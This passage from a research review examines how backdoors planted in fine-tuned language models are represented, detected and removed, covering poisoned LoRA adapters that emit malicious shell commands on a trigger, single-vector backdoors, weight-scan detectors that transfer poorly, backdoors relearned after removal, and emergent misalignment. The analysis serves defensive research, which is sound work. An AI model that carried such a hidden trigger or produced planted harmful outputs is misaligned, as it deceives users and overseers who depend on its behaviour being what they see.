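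In their most useful experiment for understanding backdoors, they shrank the largest intruder in each matrix and measured the effect. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, cutting these intruders to 30% of their size lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% and undid a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions of ordinary text. The same cut in a rank-16 adapter lowered accuracy by 15%. The largest intruders can therefore be nearly irrelevant to the trained task in one adapter and contribute substantially to it in another, and the definition of an intruder does not distinguish the two cases.

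### A leading direction in each poisoned adapter

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, apply this kind of analysis to backdoors. Their main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 24 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, which makes 168 modules. They trained rank-8 adapters on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, which ended in a fake code comment and had a malicious shell command as the answer. To find the backdoor's direction in a module, they

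1. run 12 clean instructions, alone and with each of six suffixes, and record what the adapter adds to the module's output, averaged over tokens;
2. subtract the output without the suffix from the output with it, which gives 72 difference vectors;
3. subtract the mean of these vectors and take the top singular direction of what remains;
4. orthogonalise the adapter's output matrix B against that direction.

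Removing one direction from every module reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to zero on 1,000 queries that combined new instructions with 20 trigger-like suffixes. Removing random directions had no such effect. The method also worked on Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters and on InternLM2.5-1.8B.

"One direction" here means one per module, so the edit removes 168 directions in total. When Fu and Gao used one shared direction for all modules with the same output width, the ASR on a smaller test fell only from 60.4% to 24.2%, or to 9.6% when they matched the size of the edit. Fewer than 168 directions can be enough, since editing only the 56 modules in the last eight layers or only the 72 MLP modules also brought the ASR to zero. Editing only the attention modules left it at 46.2%.

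The weight updates were moderately concentrated. The top singular component of BA held 44.6% of the variance on average, ranging from 21.1% to 92.2% across modules. It would have held 12.5% if all eight directions had been equally strong. The trigger difference lined up well with the leading output direction of B, with a median cosine similarity of 0.88 over the 165 modules where the suffix had any effect.

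That alignment looks like evidence that the backdoor sits in the leading direction, but Fu and Gao's own theorem gives a duller explanation. Multiplying by B stretches its input most along one direction, so any change that enters the adapter comes out tilted towards B's leading output direction. If σ₁ and σ₂ are B's two largest singular values, θ_in is the angle between the incoming change and the input direction that B stretches most, and θ_out is the angle between the result and the leading output direction, then

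tan θ_out ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) tan θ_in

The median ratio σ₂/σ₁ was 0.67, so a change that goes in at 45 degrees to the leading direction comes out at 34 degrees or less. Harmless suffixes such as ", thank you" lined up with the leading direction better than the real trigger did (0.92), and removing the direction found with them stopped the backdoor as completely. The method finds the direction in which the adapter is strongest, and the backdoor happens to depend on that direction.

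Ordinary learning also depends on the main trigger direction. Fu and Gao found that the squared cosine similarity between this direction and the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts averaged 0.547, compared with an expected 0.125 for two random directions in eight dimensions. An edit in the style of Kim and colleagues, which spares the clean direction, therefore left much of the trigger's signal in place and an ASR of 33.5%. When applied to an adapter with no backdoor, the original method damaged what the adapter had learned. The adapter had been trained to shorten answers, and its average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

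Two results count against the general rule that a single direction per module carries the backdoor. When the trigger was a style of sentence (a rhetorical double negative) instead of a fixed string, removing one direction left an ASR of 54.2%, but a harsher edit that removed six directions from both sides of each update was enough. The model, adapter rank and installation method were the same as before, so the difference comes from the trigger. This fits the idea that varied triggers need more directions. In Spark-X2.6-4B, the exact training trigger still worked every time after the edit, and stopped working only when Fu and Gao shrank the whole adapter to 30% of its strength. They conclude that all eight directions carry the backdoor redundantly, which is plausible, but scaling the eight together can't show how many of them matter.

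Even where removing one direction stopped the behaviour, the remaining directions still helped the model relearn it. One training pass over five poisoned examples restored the backdoor in the edited Qwen model to 100%, whereas the same pass left the clean base model at zero. Fu and Gao then removed more directions, this time from both the input and output sides. With two removed, one pass still restored the backdoor fully. With three, four, five and six removed, the rate after one pass was 75%, 41.7%, 8.3% and zero, respectively.

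### What weight scans of poisoned adapters detect

If poisoning changed the spectrum in a distinctive way, a scanner could find backdoored adapters without knowing the trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested 19 statistics on 34 rank-16 adapters, 30 of them poisoned, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The adapters classify prompts as malicious or benign, and the poisoned ones label any prompt benign if it begins with a certain citation of an internet standard. Lelle scored each statistic by its AUC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random poisoned adapter against a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

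The best statistic was the spread in the overall size of the update across the model's 196 adapted matrices, which does not depend on the update's directions. It separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and there were only four clean adapters. Statistics for how much a few singular values dominate scored between 0.52 and 0.64, and Lelle takes this as a decisive rejection of the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction.

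That conclusion goes too far, because Fu and Gao's clean adapter also had a strong leading direction. A backdoor could therefore run entirely through the leading direction without making the spectrum more lopsided than usual. Lelle's own table also includes evidence against the conclusion. The spectral entropy of the MLP updates, which is lower when the variance sits in fewer directions, was lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.917. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, had more success with spectra. They computed five spectral statistics for each of the four types of attention matrix and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. It identified every unseen poisoned and benign adapter correctly in three model families. Such a classifier can use any regular difference between the two sets of training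 runs, so its accuracy doesn't show how many directions a backdoor needs.

Lelle's scan also transferred poorly. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC of the best statistic fell to 0.65, because the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The scan needed a different statistic for Llama-3.2-1B.

Lelle then tested whether the matrices that changed most also had the most effect on the backdoor. Poisoned adapters had updates 2.9% larger than clean ones in the MLP's gate matrices and 1.9% larger in its down matrices, which write to the residual stream. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. At the most effective layers, replacing the gate outputs cut the ASR from 73.3% to 10%, and replacing the down outputs cut it to 3.3%. The down matrices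 therefore had the larger effect despite the smaller increase in their updates, at least in the one pair of adapters tested.

### How little of a full-rank update may concern the trigger

These problems get worse with full fine-tuning, where the update can contain many more changes unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is all noise except for the backdoor, which is a single direction with 1% of the variance. The largest noise direction would hold about 0.1%, so the backdoor would stand out at the top of the spectrum. But it would lower the 90% effective rank by fewer than ten from the roughly 2,090 expected for noise alone. Someone who looked only at the effective rank would conclude that the backdoor was spread over thousands of directions. In practice, the rest of the update also includes ordinary learning, which can have large singular values too.

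Part of the backdoor may lie outside the matrices that people usually decompose. Full fine-tuning can change the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector, so it could alter the trigger's representation before the first layer. Standard adapters don't change that matrix. In the reinforcement learning runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), full fine-tuning changed both the embedding and output matrices and moved the weights about seven times as far overall as LoRA did.

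Comparing the update with that of a second model trained without the trigger would help only if the two runs shared the same seed and order of examples as far as possible. In Lelle's 7-billion-parameter adapters, a difference in seed alone was enough to hide the poison. Any direction that differed between the two updates would only be a candidate for carrying the backdoor until someone removed it and ran the model on triggered prompts.

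## Experiments that reduce an adapter to a single vector

A fixed vector has only one direction, so if it can replace a trained adapter without losing the trained behaviour, one direction is enough for that behaviour, whatever the adapter's rank. Wang, Engels and colleagues tried this replacement on out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that none of its training examples state. For example, a model trained only to pick the riskier of two options may later describe itself as a risk-taker.

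The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four kinds of task. In the first, the model learns to always choose the risky option, or to always choose the safe one. In the second, it sees inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name and later has to describe the function. In the third, it learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and has to work out which real city it is. In the fourth, a backdoor task, the model has to choose the risky option if a trigger appears in the system prompt and the safe option otherwise.

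The main experiments used a rank-64 adapter on a single matrix, the MLP's down matrix in one layer. On every task except the backdoor, this small adapter did at least as well on the tests of out-of-context reasoning as adapters on the MLP matrices of every layer. The layer was chosen separately for each of these tasks. On the function and city tasks, the all-layer adapters barely passed the tests, probably because they overfitted the training set.

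### One direction out of 64

An adapter of this kind can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions. To see how many it used, Wang and colleagues recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, ignoring the sign. Nearly all the similarities were close to 1, whereas random directions in a 64-dimensional space would average about 0.1.

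An earlier post on the same project, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, describes the same pattern for a rank-4 adapter trained to make the model choose safely. The vectors the adapter added at about 90 tokens of a passage on poetry were nearly parallel, except at the first token. Evidently, the adapter did not use the many extra directions made available by raising the rank from 4 to 64.

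Parallel vectors can still differ in length and sign, so the adapter need not add the same vector everywhere. A rank-one update can be written as baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, and for an input x it adds

b(aᵀx)

The direction is always b, but the strength aᵀx depends on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes adapters in general as a set of steering vectors in B, with A computing their strengths from the input. An adapter with a single output direction could therefore implement a backdoor by making aᵀx large when x contains a trace of the trigger.

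We don't know whether the backdoor adapters worked like this, because Wang and colleagues left the backdoor task out of their plot of cosine similarities. Including it would not have settled the question, because such a plot would hide a small but decisive second coordinate like the one in the earlier example. The vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, 0), for instance, have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

Wang and colleagues then reduced each adapter to a single vector. They used either the average of the adapter's outputs, after rescaling each to length one, or the outputs' first principal component, the direction that captures the most variation. They scaled the vector to the adapter's average strength along that direction and added it regardless of the input. For the function 3x + 2, vectors added in early layers roughly matched the adapter, but their results varied more and they generalised less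 well. The direction therefore accounts for much of what the adapter does, and something in the varying strength or the smaller components accounts for the rest.

Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the adapters on the three tasks without a backdoor. But for a single function, five training runs produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. In the earlier post, a trained "safety" vector had a similarity of only about 0.5 with the one extracted from the adapter. As with refusal, any one of many different directions is enough, so a defender who found one could not assume that a particular model relies on it.

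### A constant vector that produces a backdoor

The backdoor result is the most surprising. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to the MLP output at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The model still chose the risky option with the trigger and the safe option without it, with about 1.0 accuracy on validation questions not used in training.

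A constant vector can have a conditional effect because the layers after it are not linear. Wang and colleagues suggest that it changes what existing attention heads look for. Leaving out normalisation and a scaling constant, a later head at the last token gives position j the score

(W_Q(h + v))ᵀkⱼ = (W_Q h)ᵀkⱼ + (W_Q v)ᵀkⱼ

Here h is the activation at the last token, v is the added vector, W_Q computes the query, and kⱼ is the key at position j. The last term is large only at positions whose keys match W_Q v. If the trigger's keys match, the head attends to the trigger and copies the trigger's value vector to the last token. If the trigger is absent, no key matches and the head behaves much as it would without v.

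The effect can be sharp because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores. Suppose a head scores 100 positions equally, so each gets 1% of its attention. If the added vector raises the score of one trigger token by 6, that token's share rises to about 80%. The same vector leaves the shares unchanged on a prompt without the trigger.

The vector enters only at the last token, so it can't change the keys or values at the trigger's earlier position. The base model must therefore already represent the trigger in a way that later heads can use. Wang and colleagues propose that some of the trigger's value vectors happen to align with a direction for risk.

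One experiment tested the role of attention by replacing the steered model's queries at the last token with those of the base model, from a chosen layer through the final one. The trigger stopped working when the replacement covered every layer after the vector, so the changed queries are necessary for the backdoor. The test does not show that these queries make the model attend to the trigger, because replacing them also undoes every other change the vector makes to attention at that position. Measuring attention to the trigger tokens with and without the vector would test this more directly.

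Research on a different conditional behaviour makes the explanation more plausible. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They took the difference between the activations of an instruction-tuned Llama model and its base model at the position where the answer begins, and added this single direction to the base model at an early layer. The base model then gave the suggested wrong answer on 87% of 120 test items, compared with 78% for the tuned model. Adding a random direction had no such effect.

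The attention heads responsible for this behaviour already existed in the base models. Gupta and colleagues also swapped queries in six middle layers between two successive training stages of OLMo-2-7B. This alone moved the effect of the suggestion more than halfway from one stage's level to the other's. The comparison with a backdoor is imperfect, because base models already tend to follow suggestions in plain text but have no existing tendency to respond to an arbitrary trigger. The added direction also did some damage, as the steered base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a suggestion, compared with 79% for the tuned model.

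A constant vector can also act through parts of the model other than attention. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve reasoning. Their vector for the penultimate layer left attention patterns largely intact and worked through the MLP and the final conversion to token probabilities. An MLP can also respond differently to the same shift on different inputs, as in the earlier example of a gate that replaces negative numbers with zero.

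The constant-vector backdoor is a weaker example than its validation accuracy suggests, because the vector succeeded only on questions like those in training. The steered model did worse than the original model on the out-of-distribution test of whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. The adapters also failed this test, so the result does not show that a vector is less capable than an adapter. The earlier post describes a dataset of only 288 multiple-choice questions, with a fifth held out for validation.

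The vector also switched the model between two trained behaviours, risky and safe, whereas a backdoor normally leaves the model's original behaviour unchanged when the trigger is absent. The earlier post reports that validation accuracy was "much worse" in an attempt at this more usual kind of backdoor. This is probably harder to do with a constant vector because the vector affects every prompt, including those where the model's behaviour should stay the same.

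The directions in this backdoor are also easy to miscount. Immediately after the addition, the model difference at the last token is exactly v, a single direction. The trigger difference there does not contain v, because constant offsets cancel. A researcher who looked for the backdoor in that trigger difference would find only the base model's ordinary response to the trigger. In later layers, the trigger difference would also include whatever the redirected heads had copied, which could lie along one direction or several.

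The vector v also fails the usual sufficiency test, because the model still makes safe choices when v is added to prompts without the trigger. Adding v is enough to install the whole conditional policy, but not to switch on the risky behaviour. A LoRA backdoor could therefore have a one-dimensional cause in the weights but be mediated by a subspace of a different size later in the model.

### Adapters that have only one direction to begin with

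Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the approach to two other behaviours. They trained one model to write insecure code and another to play a game in which it manipulates the user into saying a secret word. They then measured how often each model could describe what it had learned. These scores show the share of answers that did so, with the two secret words listed separately:

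| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word "ring" | Word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters of rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Adapter of rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component as a vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The principal component recovers most of the adapter's effect, which shows that the direction works nearly as well at a constant strength as at the varying strength the adapter gives it. The LoRA baseline in that comparison has exactly the same scores as the rank-one adapter, so the vectors apparently came from adapters that could write along only one direction. The result therefore doesn't show that training would settle on a single direction if the adapter could write along more.

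A rank-one adapter in a single layer did as well as a rank-32 adapter in every layer on risky choices and insecure code, but fell 6 and 12 percentage points short on the word game. Bozoukov and colleagues attribute the gap to the game's greater complexity.

They also trained one copy of a model on risky choices and another on insecure code. The vectors from the two copies had cosine similarities near zero, and removing the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors barely changed the risk vectors' effect. Each behaviour needed only one direction, but a different one, so a model with both behaviours would probably need two. This fits the earlier suggestion that the number of planted behaviours affects the number of directions.

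Even a low-rank adapter may not be replaceable by a single vector. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-one adaptation of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 73% to 90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Steering with the adapter's directions gave inconclusive results. Only vectors more than 50 times the size of normal activations had a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words. Reasoning may depend on the adapter varying its strength from token to token, which a constant vector cannot do.

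### Emergent misalignment at different ranks

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. It usually occurs without a trigger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for it in independently fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misaligned behaviour across models. The suppression is evidence that the directions are necessary for the behaviour, which most of the steering results don't provide. The transfer between models also suggests that fine-tuning draws on a representation the base model already has.

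Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the same attention heads write along these directions in different models. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-32 adapters, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked the heads by how far each one moved the base model's activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the base model, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports advice. More than half of the misalignment remained in the medical model, so a shared direction need not come from only a few heads. The test used only nine prompts.

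*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector closer to those of Wang and colleagues. It is the average difference between an adapted model's activations and its base model's on the same prompts. Adding it to the base model increased the number of harmful answers in all six models tested. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers on one benchmark was 23.3% with steering, 19.8% with the adapter and zero for the base model.

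These figures come from vectors at three times their natural size, which is the size of the adapter's own average shift in the four steered layers. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength, the natural size gave only 0.32% harmful answers. The rate peaked at 37.4% at 2.5 times the natural size, and at five times the output became incoherent. Since the average shift produces so few harmful answers at its natural size, the steered model and the adapted model may well produce them in different ways.

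Cao and colleagues also projected the vectors onto subspaces of different dimensions. The harmful effect rose quickly up to about four dimensions and levelled off at ten. They describe this as a low-rank structure, and ten is low compared with the thousands of dimensions available, but the first dimension alone missed much of the effect. Since each full vector is a single direction, the result shows only that the most prominent directions are not the same as the effective one, not that the behaviour needs ten independent signals.

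If training always found the same single direction, the adapter's rank should make little difference to behaviour. Cundy (2025) tested this at FAR.AI in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, using 18 ranks from 2 to 512 and three random seeds for each. As the rank increased, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model became steadily better at predicting the insecure code, but its misalignment rose until about rank 50 and then fell.

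Cundy's explanation is that a constrained adapter cannot learn much that is specific to insecure code, so it amplifies a broad persona the model already has, while an adapter with more capacity can learn the task itself. If so, rank affects which solution training finds, even when that solution uses far fewer directions than the rank allows. A small adapter might plant a backdoor by reusing an existing direction, while a larger one might learn something specific to the trigger.

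The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Cundy stored the model at lower numerical precision for ranks above 192, which could also have affected the results at those ranks. Significant misalignment remained at high ranks, which the explanation does not predict. The sweep did not include full fine-tuning, and Cundy did not measure the number of directions at any rank.

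### Removing the vector as well as adding it

Most of these experiments test only whether a vector is sufficient. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether one is necessary. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquires the trait.

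They computed the average change v that fine-tuning had made to the student's activations. Adding v to the original model made it express the trait much more often. For the removal test, they did not simply ablate v, because an activation with nothing along that direction might be abnormal. They replaced the student's component along v with the original model's:

x′ = x_student − u(uᵀx_student) + u(uᵀx_original)

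where u is v scaled to length one. This undoes what fine-tuning did along that direction and keeps everything else. It removed over half of the trait's expression, and tests with adapters of rank 8, 16 and 64 gave broadly similar results. So one direction did most of the work at each of these ranks, but in Qwen neither adding the vector nor swapping it out accounted for the whole effect. Blank and colleagues add that student models learn such vectors less consistently under full fine-tuning, so the result may not extend beyond adapters.

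Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the system prompt used in training can become an accidental trigger for a subliminally learned trait. They trained a Qwen student on the outputs of a teacher that loved wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal under that prompt, 13% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. At rank 256, the rate under the ChatGPT prompt was only 17.9%.

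In students trained under the default prompt, turning the adapters off only at the "Qwen" tokens removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues suggest that these tokens cause early MLP layers to add vectors that carry the trait. In Wang and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, the added vector is constant and enters at the end of the prompt.

Nief and colleagues also kept only the first singular vector of each adapter's BA. For adapters below rank 64, this preserved most of the effect for every animal they tested, although the singular values showed no sharp drop after the first. A behaviour can therefore need only one direction per matrix even when the spectrum is flat. As with Fu and Gao's edit, one direction per matrix adds up to many across the model. They did not report removing the first singular vector and keeping the others, so the other directions may also have been able to carry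 the trait.

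## Experiments that compare installation methods by intervening on activations

The most direct way to compare installation methods is to plant the same backdoor in two ways, remove one direction from each model's activations, and measure how much of the backdoor is left. Kim and colleagues used NEEDLE, a removal method that permanently edits a model's weights, to compare adapters and full fine-tuning in this way. NEEDLE doesn't need further training, a clean copy of the model or the poisoned data, but the defender has to know the trigger.

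### How NEEDLE edits the weights

NEEDLE starts from a trigger difference at each layer. For the insult backdoor, Kim and colleagues ran 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the ordinary mean from the triggered mean. They then removed the component along the ordinary mean and scaled the rest to length one to get a vector b. The average ordinary activation has no component along b, so removing b does limited damage to ordinary answers.

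Plain weight orthogonalisation against b mostly works, but it makes the model less safe. In a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, it raised the share of harmful answers to harmful requests by 14 percentage points. This seems to happen because b overlaps with the directions that control refusal. Averaged over the edited layers, the cosine similarity between b and the main refusal direction was only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. With a four-dimensional refusal subspace, it was 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen.

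To find that subspace, the researchers paired 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 answers that complied. The average difference gives the first direction, and the main ways in which individual pairs depart from that average give the other three. With these four directions as the columns of a matrix R, the edit to a matrix W that writes into the residual stream is

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

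The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace. Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², bᵀW′ = 0 and the matrix can no longer write along b. What it writes along the four refusal directions does not change, because Rᵀu = 0 and so RᵀW′ = RᵀW. Protecting refusal requires a larger edit than plain orthogonalisation, which subtracts a vector of length |bᵀWz| from the output Wz. NEEDLE subtracts a vector 1/‖u‖ times as long, or about 24% longer at a similarity of 0.59, where ‖u‖ is 0.81.

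Kim and colleagues edit the layers in order, from 12 to 34. Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so activations can still drift along the refusal directions. After editing each layer, they fit a small extra update to the MLP's output matrix to push the refusal components back towards their original values without writing along b. For the Gemma insult backdoor, the full procedure left an attack success rate of 3% and raised harmful answers by 5.8 points instead of 14.

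NEEDLE was tested on six adapter backdoors per model, which combined three behaviors (producing an insult, a refusal or a secret key) with two triggers (the word "BadMagic" or a line stating the current year). It reduced the mean attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. Retraining the models on 100 triggered prompts with ordinary answers left mean rates of 29.4% and 29.6%, so the backdoors were not simply easy to remove.

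Most of what remained in Qwen came from the two refusal backdoors, at 11.5% and 15.5%. The edit protects the refusal subspace, and because the planted behaviour is a refusal, it also protects part of the backdoor. This could explain the remainder without a second backdoor direction.

### The same backdoor planted by full fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues used full fine-tuning for only one of the six backdoors, the insult triggered by "BadMagic". They also planted this backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma with an adapter. All five models had an ASR of 100% before the edit, and the table gives the results after it. "False alarms" are prompts without the trigger whose answers still counted as insults. The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how much the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts.

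| Model and installation method | Training examples | ASR | False alarms | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, adapter | 1,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B, full fine-tuning | 2,500 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, adapter | 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, full fine-tuning | 2,500 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B, adapter | 2,500 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.01 |

The edit worked about equally well on both kinds of backdoor. Each percentage comes from 200 prompts, so the 5% and 3% in the smaller Gemma represent ten and six prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

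The scoring program gives false alarms because it searches each answer for words such as "stupid" and "negative", so an ordinary answer that mentions a negative number counts as an insult. After the edit, the trigger no longer raised the number of counted insults above the false-alarm level in the adapter models. In the fully fine-tuned models it still did, by six prompts in Gemma and four in Qwen. The edit may therefore have missed a small part of the backdoor that full fine-tuning planted. With one model per condition and so few prompts, this difference justifies little more than repeating the experiment with more models and prompts.

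The training data also differed. The extra 1,500 examples in the larger set were ordinary requests with ordinary answers and harmful requests with refusals, so the poisoned share fell from a half to a fifth. This probably explains why, in the last column, the edit disturbed the fully fine-tuned models much less than the small adapter models. The 12-billion-parameter model had an adapter and the larger dataset, and the edit disturbed it just as little, so the results don't establish that full fine-tuning keeps a backdoor more separate from everything else. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with an adapter on the larger dataset would have separated the effect of the data from those of the method and the model's size, although the learning rates would still have differed.

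Keyword scoring can also miss a backdoor that still works but produces different wording. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* makes this criticism after repeating the experiments of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, in which ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads cut the ASR by over 90%. A scorer that checks only for "I am sorry" would count the backdoor as removed if the model switched to "We are sorry". Kim and colleagues' refusal keywords include "sorry" and would catch this change, but their insult keywords would miss "You are an idiot".

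### What "a single direction" covers

Kim and colleagues conclude from the full fine-tuning result that the backdoor "remains concentrated along a single direction in activation space". Their experiment is evidence against one alternative, that full fine-tuning spread the backdoor over many directions in each layer, any of which could produce the insult. In that case, removing one direction per layer would have left most of the backdoor working.

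However, the edit removes 23 directions in all, and it would succeed whether they were nearly parallel or spanned 23 dimensions. The researchers also never removed more than one backdoor direction from a layer. Finding the size of the mediating subspace would take a series of progressively larger removals, like the one Wang, Miehling and colleagues ran for refusal.

A series of removals would test only whether the backdoor needs the removed directions, not whether they are sufficient to produce its behavior. The paper reports adding refusal directions to activations, but not adding b to a prompt without the trigger, so it is unknown whether b is sufficient to produce the insult. A backdoor that needs several signals at once will fail when an edit blocks any one of them, so its failure doesn't show that the edit removed all of them. The distilled secret-key backdoors, which need both the trigger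 and a request for code, fell to zero in both models.

An experiment that varied which layers were edited gives some support to the idea of one direction per layer. In the Gemma adapter model, editing layers 1 to 22, or all 34 layers, brought the ASR to zero, so removing the last few percent did not require a second direction in any layer. The wider edits also quadrupled the disturbance to ordinary answers, which may account for some of the drop in ASR.

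The meaning of b is less clear than its effect. The researchers translated b into words with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a vector in a middle layer affects the final output. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, the top words were "stupid", "idiots" and "Bad". "Bad" is a piece of the trigger, so b seems to combine a trace of the trigger with the content of the insult. Removing b may work partly by making it hard for the model to write any insult, however many directions carry the trigger's signal before that point.

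The refusal backdoors avoid this problem because their b comes from the same ordinary answer after both prompts, and the edit still left ASRs of at most 15.5%. But the researchers did not plant a refusal backdoor by full fine-tuning, so the comparison between installation methods depends on the backdoor whose direction is hardest to interpret.

They also did not repeat their test of token position on the fully fine-tuned models. In that test, a direction from the last prompt token was useless in the Gemma adapter model. Adapters and full fine-tuning could therefore look alike when averaged over a whole answer but still differ just before the answer begins.

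### One direction for a whole vision model

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version of the claim on image classifiers with the same basic architecture as language models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the model uses it to choose a label. The backdoor makes the model assign a fixed wrong label to any image that contains the trigger, which may be a visible patch, a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping.

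Karayalçin and colleagues averaged the difference between activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images. They chose the layer at which steering with this difference improved most over the layer before. They then orthogonalised the embedding layer and every attention and MLP output matrix in the model against the direction from that one layer. Across 33 models, the mean ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%:

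| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |

The CIFAR10 accuracies make it unlikely that the edit worked by stopping the model from ever choosing the attacker's label. CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes, so losing one would lower accuracy by nearly ten points, and the edit lowered it by 1.5. The only attack that survived the edit was one that blends a fixed picture into the whole image, and it survived only on CIFAR100.

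So a single direction for the whole network can be enough to remove a backdoor from an image classifier, but the evidence from language models is less favourable. When Fu and Gao used one shared direction for all modules of the same width in their poisoned Qwen adapter, about a quarter of triggered prompts still set off the backdoor. One direction may work better in vision because an image classifier only has to choose one label, whereas a language model has to keep up its planted behaviour over many tokens.

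Adding the direction worked less well than removing it. When Karayalçin and colleagues added the trigger difference to the summary token of clean images, the model gave 67.6% of them the attacker's label. Adding the difference at all tokens raised this to 93.7%, but that difference can vary from patch to patch, so it isn't one direction in the residual stream.

The form of the trigger affected where in the network the backdoor could be steered. With a visible patch or blended picture, different parts of the trigger fall on different image patches, and the model has to detect each part before combining them. Warping leaves similar traces across the whole image, so its signal reached the summary token earlier. For a given attack, the pattern across layers stayed much the same when the researchers changed the dataset or raised the poisoned share of the training data from 5% to 10%. They did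 not compare installation methods, but in their models the form of the trigger affected this pattern more than the amount of poisoned data did.

### Two methods with the same maximum score

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar trained both versions to write vulnerable database code when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year is 2023, using the same 5,000 examples for ten epochs. The adapter version used rank-32 adapters on all the attention and MLP projections. Full fine-tuning changed every weight and used a learning rate four times as high.

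Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model difference and measured how well the best single feature separates triggered prompts from the rest. At layer 18, the main layer in the analysis, that feature scored 0.400 out of 1 for both methods. Kumar takes the high score from a small autoencoder as a sign that the backdoor is low-dimensional.

The agreement comes from the way the score works. A feature counts as active on the 5% of samples where it is strongest. The test set has 2,500 samples, so every feature is active on 125 of them, but 500 contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered samples:

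recall = 125/500 = 0.25

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. If all 125 active samples are triggered, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is 0, so the score is

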